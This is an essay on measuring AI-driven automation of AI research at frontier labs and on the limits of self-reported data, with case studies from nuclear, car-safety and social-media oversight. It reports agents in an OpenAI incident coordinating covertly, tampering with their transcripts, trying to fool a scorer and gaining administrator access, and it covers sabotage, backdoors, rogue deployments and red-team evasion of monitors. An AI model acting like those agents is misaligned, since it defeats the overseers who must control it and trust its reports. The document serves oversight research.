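METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release was not enough to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's most capable models were unavailable to customers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three of them between July and October and kept all three in-house. Staff were using its best internal model for research. An oversight body that counted only released models would have missed the company's most capable ones.

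### What the internal-use summary requires

SB 53 has one provision on internal use, which Cal OES reproduces on its portal page. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models inside the company. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing.

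The word "any" gives the developer a lot of discretion. A company that made no assessment that quarter seems to have nothing to summarise, though it would have to reconcile this with its published framework, which must explain how it assesses and manages risk from internal use. The provision doesn't define an assessment, set a length for the summary or require it to contain any particular figure, so one company could comply with a page of reassurance and another with a 40-page analysis.

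The summary also covers only frontier models, as the law defines them. Based on Jared Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are probably below the law's compute threshold, so the summary would not cover their use inside the company either.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing compulsory reporting either covers internal AI research inadequately or fails to specify what companies should measure. Its co-authors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

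### Extent, pace and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for what to put in the summary. It covers AI research automation, the use of AI to develop AI by choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It separates three things that a regulator might want to know: how much of this work AI does; how fast AI is progressing as a result, and whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research; and the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

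Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. Suppose agents make 200 changes a week that need careful review, and staff review 150 of them, leaving a gap of 50. A year later the agents make 600 such changes a week, and better review tools let the staff cover 450. The staff are doing three times as much oversight, but the gap has also tripled, to 150. If the company reported only the number of reviews, its oversight would appear to have improved.

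The proposal has 14 metrics, which fall into four groups according to how a company would collect them.

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on those tasks; staged sabotage to see whether monitoring catches it; tests for misaligned behaviour; the fall in compute needed to reach a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI use in high-stakes decisions |
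| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work, by level of review; attempts by AI systems to subvert the research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; distribution of compute; capital share of research spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |

The experiments mostly share the weaknesses of capability tests. The records describe what has already happened inside the company, so they are better evidence of automation, but a worrying trend may appear in them too late to act on.

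A few of the 14 metrics need no government involvement. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from sites such as LinkedIn, and companies already publish results on research tasks because good scores attract customers and recruits. The share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects comes closest to measuring the oversight gap. It is among the harder metrics to collect because, although engineers can usually agree on what a bug is, scientists may disagree for years about whether an analysis is wrong.

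### Four figures for confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues identify four metrics as promising for reports to governments and suggest that companies submit them confidentially. They rate each for how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff must judge how much the AI mattered |
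| AI subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Unclear definition; many incidents go unnoticed |
| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High | Companies sort their computing into different categories |
| Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate | Rises for many reasons besides automation |

The two easiest metrics to collect reveal the least about danger. An accountant could calculate the capital share in an afternoon, but an official could not learn from it whether anyone was checking the agents' work.

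**AI use in high-stakes decisions** would be measured with a short survey that staff complete whenever the company makes a decision such as starting a large training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. They would tick whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe any human oversight of it. A company could add the questions to the approval form that managers already sign.

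The company chooses which decisions count as high-stakes, and researchers may understate the AI's part to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. The question about adopting recommendations unchanged is probably the most reliable, since an auditor could compare the AI's draft with the final decision.

**AI subversion incidents** are cases in which an AI system tried to undermine real research work, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. The company would record what the system attempted, when and in what task, how staff found out, how severe it was, and whether it looked deliberate or like a misunderstood instruction. These records would cover much that SB 53 leaves out, because they would include attempts that failed or hurt no one. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that in the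 Hugging Face intrusion, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The attempted tampering would count as a subversion incident on its own.

Like any count of incidents, this one needs to be reported with a detection rate, which staged attacks can help to estimate. In a test published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Another METR employee attacked OpenAI's monitoring with someone from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

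**Distribution of compute** shows how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, testing, serving customers and running its own agents. The most informative figure is internal inference, the compute used to run trained models for the company's own work. If it grows faster than inference for customers, the company is probably handing more of its own work to AI, rather than just getting bigger. California's expert panel recommended a similar measure when it called for developers to disclose the compute they use to automate AI development.

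OpenAI already tracks similar figures. Its research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026, agents were still working less time than people. By mid-August, daily use by the median researcher using coding agents was worth more than $600 at customer prices, and for the heaviest tenth it was worth more than $7,000.

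Those figures make it hard to argue that nobody could measure this. They are weaker evidence of how much research the agents do. An agent-workday can be spent on useless attempts, and the dollar figure would fall if OpenAI cut its prices while its researchers used just as many tokens. A more efficient model would also lower the compute figure, even if people took back none of the work.

### How capital share can mislead

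Capital share is the part of research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI takes over people's work, a company should spend more on compute relative to salaries. The table below shows a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion on research this year, along with four scenarios for next year, in millions of dollars.

| | Compute | Staff | Other | Capital share | Share of compute that runs internal agents |
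|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 600 | 300 | 100 | 60% | 10% |
| A much bigger training run | 1,140 | 300 | 100 | 74% | 5% |
| Chip prices rise by half | 900 | 300 | 100 | 69% | 10% |
| Agents replace a third of the staff budget | 840 | 200 | 100 | 74% | 36% |
| Agents take on the same work, and the company hires more people | 840 | 460 | 100 | 60% | 36% |

The company that bought a bigger training run and the one that replaced staff with agents both report 74%. The share goes up nine points when prices rise, although nobody has changed how they work. In the last row, agents do far more than before, but the share is the same.

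That last case is realistic. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. A company might well hire during the period a regulator is worried about.

The right-hand column distinguishes the cases, so a body that asks for capital share should also ask for the distribution of compute. Without that distribution, an official who saw capital share jump from 60% to 74% would have to ask the company why.

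Spending data could also help estimate whether progress would accelerate if AI did all AI research, as Chan, Winter and colleagues describe. Better AI would then mean more research labour, which would produce better AI, but each advance may be harder to find than the last. Economists describe the balance between these forces with a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady at 1 and fades below it. Estimates from historical data on three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain. Legislators considering a limit on automated research would have good reason to want better estimates, which require knowing how companies divide their spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

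### What staff surveys can establish

Asking researchers how much AI helps them takes little effort, and companies have come to rely on it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, citing a staff survey as part of the evidence. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the survey weak because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of it.

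METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

An official at Cal OES who received a summary of such an assessment would have read, correctly, that the risk was very low. But the official would have had no way to discover that the evidence didn't support that conclusion, because a summary can leave out the sample size and the wording of the questions.

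A larger sample solves only one of these problems. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. But a survey of any size depends on people knowing how much faster AI makes them. The best evidence that they don't is a trial METR ran in 2025. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden on each task.

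The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the new results are an unreliable guide to the current effect. Participants chose which tasks to submit, and some held back those they did not want to do without AI. One told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks where AI helps most, which probably made AI look less useful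 than it was.

The finding that still holds is the gap between perception and measurement, and nobody has shown that it has closed. It could even have reversed, since people who use AI for everything may forget how slow the work used to be and underestimate the time AI saves them.

Other estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Anthropic's staff put their gain from one of the Mythos models at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy if it had no AI but every technical employee could work four hours in each hour. The post calls this very unlikely and offers a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times.

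Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, used data on code output instead of opinions. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output would have grown by less than that. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every model Kwa tried showed researchers' output more than doubling. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and the assumption is a large one because AI systems can write verbose code.

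By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is different from a gain for the company. If AI makes half of a researcher's 40-hour week 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the week's work takes about 22 hours. The researcher is then less than twice as productive, even if the twelvefold figure is accurate for the tasks they had in mind.

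### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in autumn 2026

The most detailed look inside a developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it for 11 weeks. METR had scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and agent spending, counts of code, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, according to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

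METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration, roughly 80% on a very uncertain estimate, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. People still directed the work, and AI mainly assisted them. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as new data arrived.

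METR published a second document the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had told the public in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

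Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. On research automation, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration and that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures behind these findings, including a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of production code, and the share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

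| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | METR, with Anthropic's data | The company |
| Conclusion | About twice the earlier pace | No significant acceleration |
| Growth of the company's capability index, against its earlier trend | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.3 times, not statistically significant |
| Start of the newer period | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Share of code written by AI | More than 80% (May 2026) | More than 75% |
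| Work done by agents alone | 26% of research work, with only high-level supervision (August 2026) | 11.9% of code changes (September 2026) |

The two conclusions are closer than they sound. Google's index grew by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, up from 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, which is the low end of the range that METR found plausible for Anthropic. The increase was not statistically significant, meaning that about half a year of data could not rule out chance, but this doesn't show that the pace stayed the same. Google's newest model, Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

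The shares of code that AI writes are almost identical, so this metric can't be a good measure of how much AI speeds up research, though companies often quote it. The shares of work that agents do alone can't be compared, because one is a share of research and the other is a share of code changes.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the company's faster progress to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since Google had released further models after October. But Kavukcuoglu was talking to a newspaper about Google's recovery against its rivals, while the October document was about risk. An official who receives risk documents every quarter should ask for an explanation when one doesn't match what the company tells the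 press.

METR and Google also had to choose which earlier period to compare with. Anthropic's safety policy, as Chan and colleagues describe it, sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured against the 2018–2024 pace, whereas METR's baseline starts in 2024. If a law set a trigger of "twice the normal pace", a company could put itself above or below the trigger by choosing which years count as normal.

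### Trade secrets, cost and ambiguous signals

Companies object most strongly to losing secrets. Anthropic had the right to redact the METR assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

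The roadmap argument is serious, because a regulator worried about acceleration shouldn't want to spread the methods behind it. But it applies mainly to publication and has much less force against a confidential report to a public body, which SB 53 already requires. The figures that Chan and colleagues propose are also less revealing than what METR saw, since a competitor would learn almost nothing about technique from a capital share of 74%.

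Confidentiality depends on the recipient's security. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A state office holding a quarterly file on every frontier developer would be a more attractive target than METR.

Industry-wide aggregates, in which a trusted body combines the companies' figures and reports only the total or average, work badly with so few companies. If four developers devote an average of 30% of their research compute to internal agents, all four could be near 30%, or one could be at 60% and the others at 20%. A regulator would respond to these cases very differently. Each company could also subtract its own figure to learn its rivals' average. One at 20% would learn that the other three averaged 33%. Aggregates are better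 suited to an oversight body's public reports than to the data it collects from developers.

Some measures are much harder to collect than others. Companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes, and they track compute because it is so expensive. Monitoring for subversion takes substantial engineering work, but a company that runs thousands of agents needs it anyway. Software that records how researchers spend their day would raise privacy objections. An investigation like METR's takes the most work. It lasted 11 weeks and took a lot of time from two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject, so no company could repeat it every quarter.

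The hardest objection to answer is that the metrics are ambiguous, because each of the four can change for an innocent reason. Chan and colleagues reply that officials should read them together. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-produced work are also rising, the two trends together are much more concerning than either alone. The table of invented spending figures works the same way.

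Reading the metrics together doesn't reveal a bottleneck. AI might do 95% of a company's research tasks while progress still depends on people for the last 5%, such as choosing the direction of research. When AI takes over those tasks, measured automation rises only from 95% to 100%, but the pace of progress could jump. Quarterly figures would have looked steady until then. An oversight body could get some warning by asking each developer which tasks its staff still have to do themselves and what happened the last time an agent tried them.

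## What happens when the overseen supply the data

Nearly all the figures a developer could report about its own use of AI would come from its own records, and an oversight body would have to take most of them on trust. Other overseers have long worked this way. Nuclear regulators rely on figures from the power plants, car regulators rely on claims that carmakers pass on, and the board that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions relies on the company's answers. Self-reported data can fail in four ways:

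- **Failure to notice.** The company doesn't know that the event happened. An agent copies a customer's files, and no monitor raises an alert.
- **Failure to report.** The company knows, or has the evidence in its files, but the regulator never hears of it.
- **Misleading report.** A report arrives but leaves out or blurs the part that mattered.
- **Changed behaviour.** Every report is accurate, but staff act less safely because somebody is counting, for instance by delaying a takeover to keep a self-driving car's disengagement count down.

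The remedy depends on the failure. A heavier fine for not reporting, for example, does nothing about an event that the company never noticed.

### Nuclear plants and the manual shutdown

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, collects figures called performance indicators from every plant each quarter. Submitting them is voluntary, but all operators do it, according to NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000). One of the main indicators counts scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of a reactor when something goes wrong:

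indicator = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ critical hours in the last four quarters × 7,000

Critical hours are those in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction. A reactor that runs about 80% of the time has roughly 7,000 critical hours a year, so the rate per 7,000 hours is close to the number of scrams in a year. Two scrams in 8,000 hours give a rate of 1.75. The NRC shows no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because one scram would be enough to move it into a worse band. A rate based on agent-hours would need a similar minimum for developers with few of them.

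The NRC sorts the results into four colours, which NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains.

| Colour | Performance | Typical added chance of core damage, per reactor per year | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Within the industry's normal range | Negligible | No extra oversight |
| White | Outside the normal range but acceptable | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Possibly more oversight |
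| Yellow | Acceptable, with much less safety margin | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Specific NRC action |
| Red | Unacceptable loss of safety margin | More than 1 in 10,000 | The strongest response |

NRC staff set the green limit at a value that about 95% of plants had stayed within. In 2016 a fourth unplanned scram moved the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey from green to white, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. To set the yellow and red limits for scrams, analysts raised the scram rate in computer models of reactor accidents until the chance of core damage rose by the amount in the table. Some indicators have no red limit because the NRC couldn't connect them to risk in this way. An AI oversight body could set something like a green limit after a few years of reports, but it has no accepted model for turning a rate of agent escapes into a probability of disaster.

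Before relying on the indicators, the NRC tested them on 17 plants that it had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but were worse at identifying average ones. Some of the poorly rated plants had design faults that no indicator measured. The NRC therefore inspects every plant as well, and its inspectors regularly check the figures that operators submit. According to *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, every unplanned scram leads to at least a follow-up inspection.

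The indicator includes manual scrams, in which an operator shuts the reactor down by hand. In March 2000, days before the system started, plant managers raised the concern that an operator watching a fault get worse might hold off because one more scram would take the plant out of the green band. A task force draft from that April, published by the NRC (2000), warned of the same thing.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that once people are judged by a measure, they change their behaviour to score better on it, and the measure becomes a poorer guide to what it was meant to track. Here the change in behaviour would also be dangerous in itself.

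The industry proposed counting any unplanned shutdown, by any method, that took the reactor out of operation within 15 minutes. In a six-month pilot, the old and new definitions both counted the same eight events. But when staff went through all 92 scrams from 2000, they found 13 that the new definition would probably have missed (NRC 2002). A simple clarification would have recovered six, but nobody could find workable wording for the other seven. The new definition also left a reason to hesitate before shutting down manually, since a quick manual shutdown still counted, and the NRC kept the old indicator.

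None of these documents describes an operator who hesitated, so the size of the effect is unknown. Counting automatic scrams too probably weakens the temptation to wait, because an operator who waits gains only if the fault clears before the reactor's protection system acts. If an oversight body counts how often developers' staff shut off an agent, it could reduce the same temptation by also counting shut-offs by automatic safeguards.

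The trade body now wants the NRC to drop a second indicator, which counts scrams with complications. Riti argues that this indicator relabels events the NRC already counts and inspects, and that it caused four of the eight questions operators have formally raised about the indicators since 2022. When the NRC tested it on past events, it flagged every scram the agency had considered significant, wherever there was enough information to tell. Both sides can be right, since an accurate indicator can still be redundant. But this one is redundant only while the inspections continue, and the law the paper cites in support also tells the NRC to make its inspections more efficient.

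### Honda's missing claims

American law requires carmakers to send the road-safety agency NHTSA early-warning reports every quarter. The reports must include every claim or notice of a death or injury, along with counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage. The agency uses them to look for defects that might need a recall.

Between 2003 and 2014, Honda failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims to NHTSA (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2015). NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company gives several reasons. Some claims never reached NHTSA because staff had not entered the date they arrived, and others because of coding problems. According to Honda's own account, published by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, the program passed on only claims that matched one of NHTSA's codes for vehicle parts. Honda had also decided that a "notice" did not include documents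 from third parties, such as police reports.

The software faults look accidental and the reading of "notice" was a choice, but all of them lowered the count. A developer that generates its incident reports from a database could lose cases in the same way, for instance if the program skips uncategorized alerts.

Honda's underreporting of death and injury claims was at first partly unintentional. But Honda admitted that it learned of the omissions in 2011 and waited three years to act, according to Claims Journal's *Feds End Honda Probe for Failing to Report Deaths, Injuries* (2016). The Center for Auto Safety then accused it of not reporting two cases connected with Takata airbags, which could rupture. An outside investigation later found eight claims related to the Takata recalls, among others, according to The Truth About Cars' *Honda Admits Underreporting US Death, Injury Claims Since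 2003* (2014).

Honda paid $70 million in January 2015, half for leaving out the death and injury claims and half for leaving out warranty claims and customer campaigns. Each half was the legal maximum, and the first came to about $20,000 for each missing claim. Honda also had to write reporting procedures, train its staff and pay for two outside audits. It agreed in advance that the audit reports would be public and that it would not claim any part was privileged or confidential.

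### What the regulator did with the data

NHTSA had a chance to catch the omissions years earlier. In late 2011 or early 2012, two of its employees phoned Honda because the company's early-warning data did not match the injuries it had reported in an airbag recall. Honda never fully explained the difference, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until Honda came forward in October 2014.

*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) is an audit of the agency's defects office by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records but told the auditors it had never done so. The head of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Staff could also ask a company for the documents behind its figures, which they did about 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009 but only four times a year on average from 2010 to 2014.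 Staff blamed the drop on their workload. The office also found in 2004 that a maker of recreational vehicles was not reporting required death and injury data, but took no action until 2014.

The categories also caused problems. NHTSA had 24 codes for vehicles that can have more than 15,000 parts. A faulty airbag component inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or the electrical system. When companies asked which code to use, staff declined to advise them. Staff said that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid using the word "fire". The investigators who were supposed to work from the resulting totals told the auditors that the totals were of little use.

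The audit also described a failure that better reporting would not have fixed. In 2007 General Motors gave NHTSA a state trooper's report that named the ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags had not opened in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither noted the connection. By the time of the audit, the defective switches had been linked to more than 110 deaths. The office received about 330 consumer complaints a day and had eight people to screen them.

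### Cruise leaves out the dragging

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors, easily noticed its crash of 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires a report within a day and an update on the tenth day. The form asks for a description of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* give the sequence:

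| Date | What Cruise told NHTSA |
|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | Staff describe the crash on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They try to play the footage, but technical trouble stops the part that shows it. |
| 3 October, later | Cruise sends the full video. Its written one-day report leaves out the dragging. |
| 11 October | The ten-day report leaves it out again. |
| 3 November | An updated report describes it for the first time. |

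Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also admitted to providing a false record intended to influence a federal investigation, paid a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to three years of conditions. Prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks them. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four more that needed extra detail.

SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that NHTSA found the omission by watching the video, which it had requested. The agency therefore had an accurate record on the first day, but the written one was wrong for a month. Anyone compiling statistics from the forms in October would have recorded a less serious crash. For an AI incident, the equivalent of the video is the agent's log, which no state asks for on its incident form.

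The consent order requires Cruise to report, for at least two years, data that the crash form had not collected. Every 90 days, Cruise must give NHTSA its miles by postcode, its software changes, known traffic violations and the safety measures it uses to decide whether to expand or cut back. NHTSA thus got exposure data from one company through a settlement, but its standing order still doesn't require companies to report such data.

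### A board that could only ask

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its broader recommendations do not, and the Board cannot compel evidence.

The Board had trouble getting information about a programme called cross-check. When a listed user, such as a politician or celebrity, posted something that seemed to break the rules, Facebook left it up until staff had reviewed it again. In 2021 the company asked the Board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, but did not mention the programme until the Board asked whether his accounts had gone through the ordinary process. The company told the Board that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions".

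That September, the *Wall Street Journal* used documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, to describe the programme. The programme had covered 5.8 million users in 2020, according to CNN's *Facebook kept its own oversight board in the dark*. Facebook explained that the numbers seemed small to teams handling millions of decisions a day, but accepted that the phrase could mislead. The Board could have tested the phrase immediately by asking for the number of users and the total number of decisions.

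The Oversight Board (2021) concluded in October that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". By the Board's published count, Facebook had answered 130 of the 156 questions it was asked about the Board's cases, partly answered 12 and declined 14. By then Facebook had asked the Board to review cross-check and had agreed to hand over the documents that an employee had leaked and the newspaper had reported on.

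The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) reports that Meta answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions fully, 11 partly and five not at all, and took months over some. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether decisions under cross-check were more accurate than ordinary ones, although the Board had asked for those error rates in May 2021. An overseer can't get data that a company doesn't collect, even by asking better questions. The Board also learned that users could not appeal to it over about a third of the posts in the programme.

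Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, gave the company's response in March 2023 in an update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021). He said Meta would adopt 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five. Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reported that Meta would not disclose who was on the lists. Publicity and persistence therefore changed much of the programme, but only to the extent that Meta agreed.

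### METR inside four developers

When METR assesses AI developers, its position is closer to the Oversight Board's than to NHTSA's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public version itself, and the companies saw it a week early but could not veto it.

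This improved on earlier arrangements, under which some companies could review and approve METR's reports before publication. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made one very hard to shut down.

METR is unusually frank about the weaknesses of this process. Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved its disclosures, so the public report could look the same if a fifth company had joined and left after seeing its draft. Companies could redact or anonymise what they liked, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly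 relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a regulator would want when deciding which developer to inspect first.

METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these choices. It takes no payment for its assessments, but companies provide access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An assessor that depends on companies for future access has a reason to avoid offending them, even if they don't pay it.

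The access still produced evidence that a form would not have. Companies told METR privately about incidents involving their agents, and METR used these alongside public ones. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors got past them with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The test gave direct evidence of what the monitors miss, which a company can't get by counting the incidents it noticed.

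### Who may look, and at what

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine what had happened, though no law required it to. They worked for six days across July and August and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

The investigators found that more agents had taken part than the public knew. Most of the agents that attacked were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. Most accounts had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their test, but the agents had already worked out how to get those. Locking up the answers, the obvious remedy if those accounts had been right, would therefore have done little.

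The investigation had two large limits. Its scope excluded an incident between 13 and 19 July in which, according to OpenAI's own report, agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence did not rule out agents having set up lasting copies of themselves inside the company, although he doubted that they had. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help read thousands of pages of transcripts, and said they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

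People disagree about whether outsiders should have a right to this access. The companies' case against such a right is partly about secrecy, as with the details that Anthropic cut from METR's later assessment. Another argument is practical. OpenAI disclosed more than it had to, and companies criticised for a narrow invitation may not issue another. METR thinks regular outside assessment should become standard, with clearer rules on what the assessor and the public get to see.

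The second view is stronger for serious incidents. A federal statute let NHTSA demand information, so it could ask for Cruise's video without having to consider whether Cruise would invite it back. Investigators with a similar power could have followed the evidence into the week of 13 July. Voluntary access seems better suited to routine assessment, where the visitors want staff to talk freely and missing something does less harm.

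### Which check catches which failure

Overseers have five main ways to check self-reported data, apart from staging incidents to measure how many a company detects.

| Check | Failure to notice | Failure to report | Misleading report | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of records | Finds events that are in the logs but that nobody spotted | Strong, as with Honda | Strong if the auditor sees the raw records | Weak |
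| Inspection on site | Sometimes | Strong, if inspectors choose what to look at | Strong | The best chance, since inspectors can watch and question staff |
| Matching against outside sources | Strong if an outsider was affected | Strong, as with the Takata cases | Strong, as with the Cruise video | None |
| Whistleblowers | Weak, since an employee has to have noticed | Strong | Strong, as with cross-check | Fair, since staff know when they are under pressure |
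| Penalties for false or missing reports | None, and they may discourage looking | Deter, if discovery is likely | Deter, if the statement is specific | None, and they may make it worse |

Audits and inspections usually work from samples, which catch widespread failures more reliably than isolated ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 internal alerts in a year and inspectors pull 100 at random. If the developer wrongly left 20 of the alerts out of its reports, the inspectors have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If it hid a single serious incident, they have a 10% chance of finding it. A random sample would very likely expose a fault like Honda's but would probably miss one hidden incident. To find that, inspectors need a lead from another source, such as an employee or a victim.

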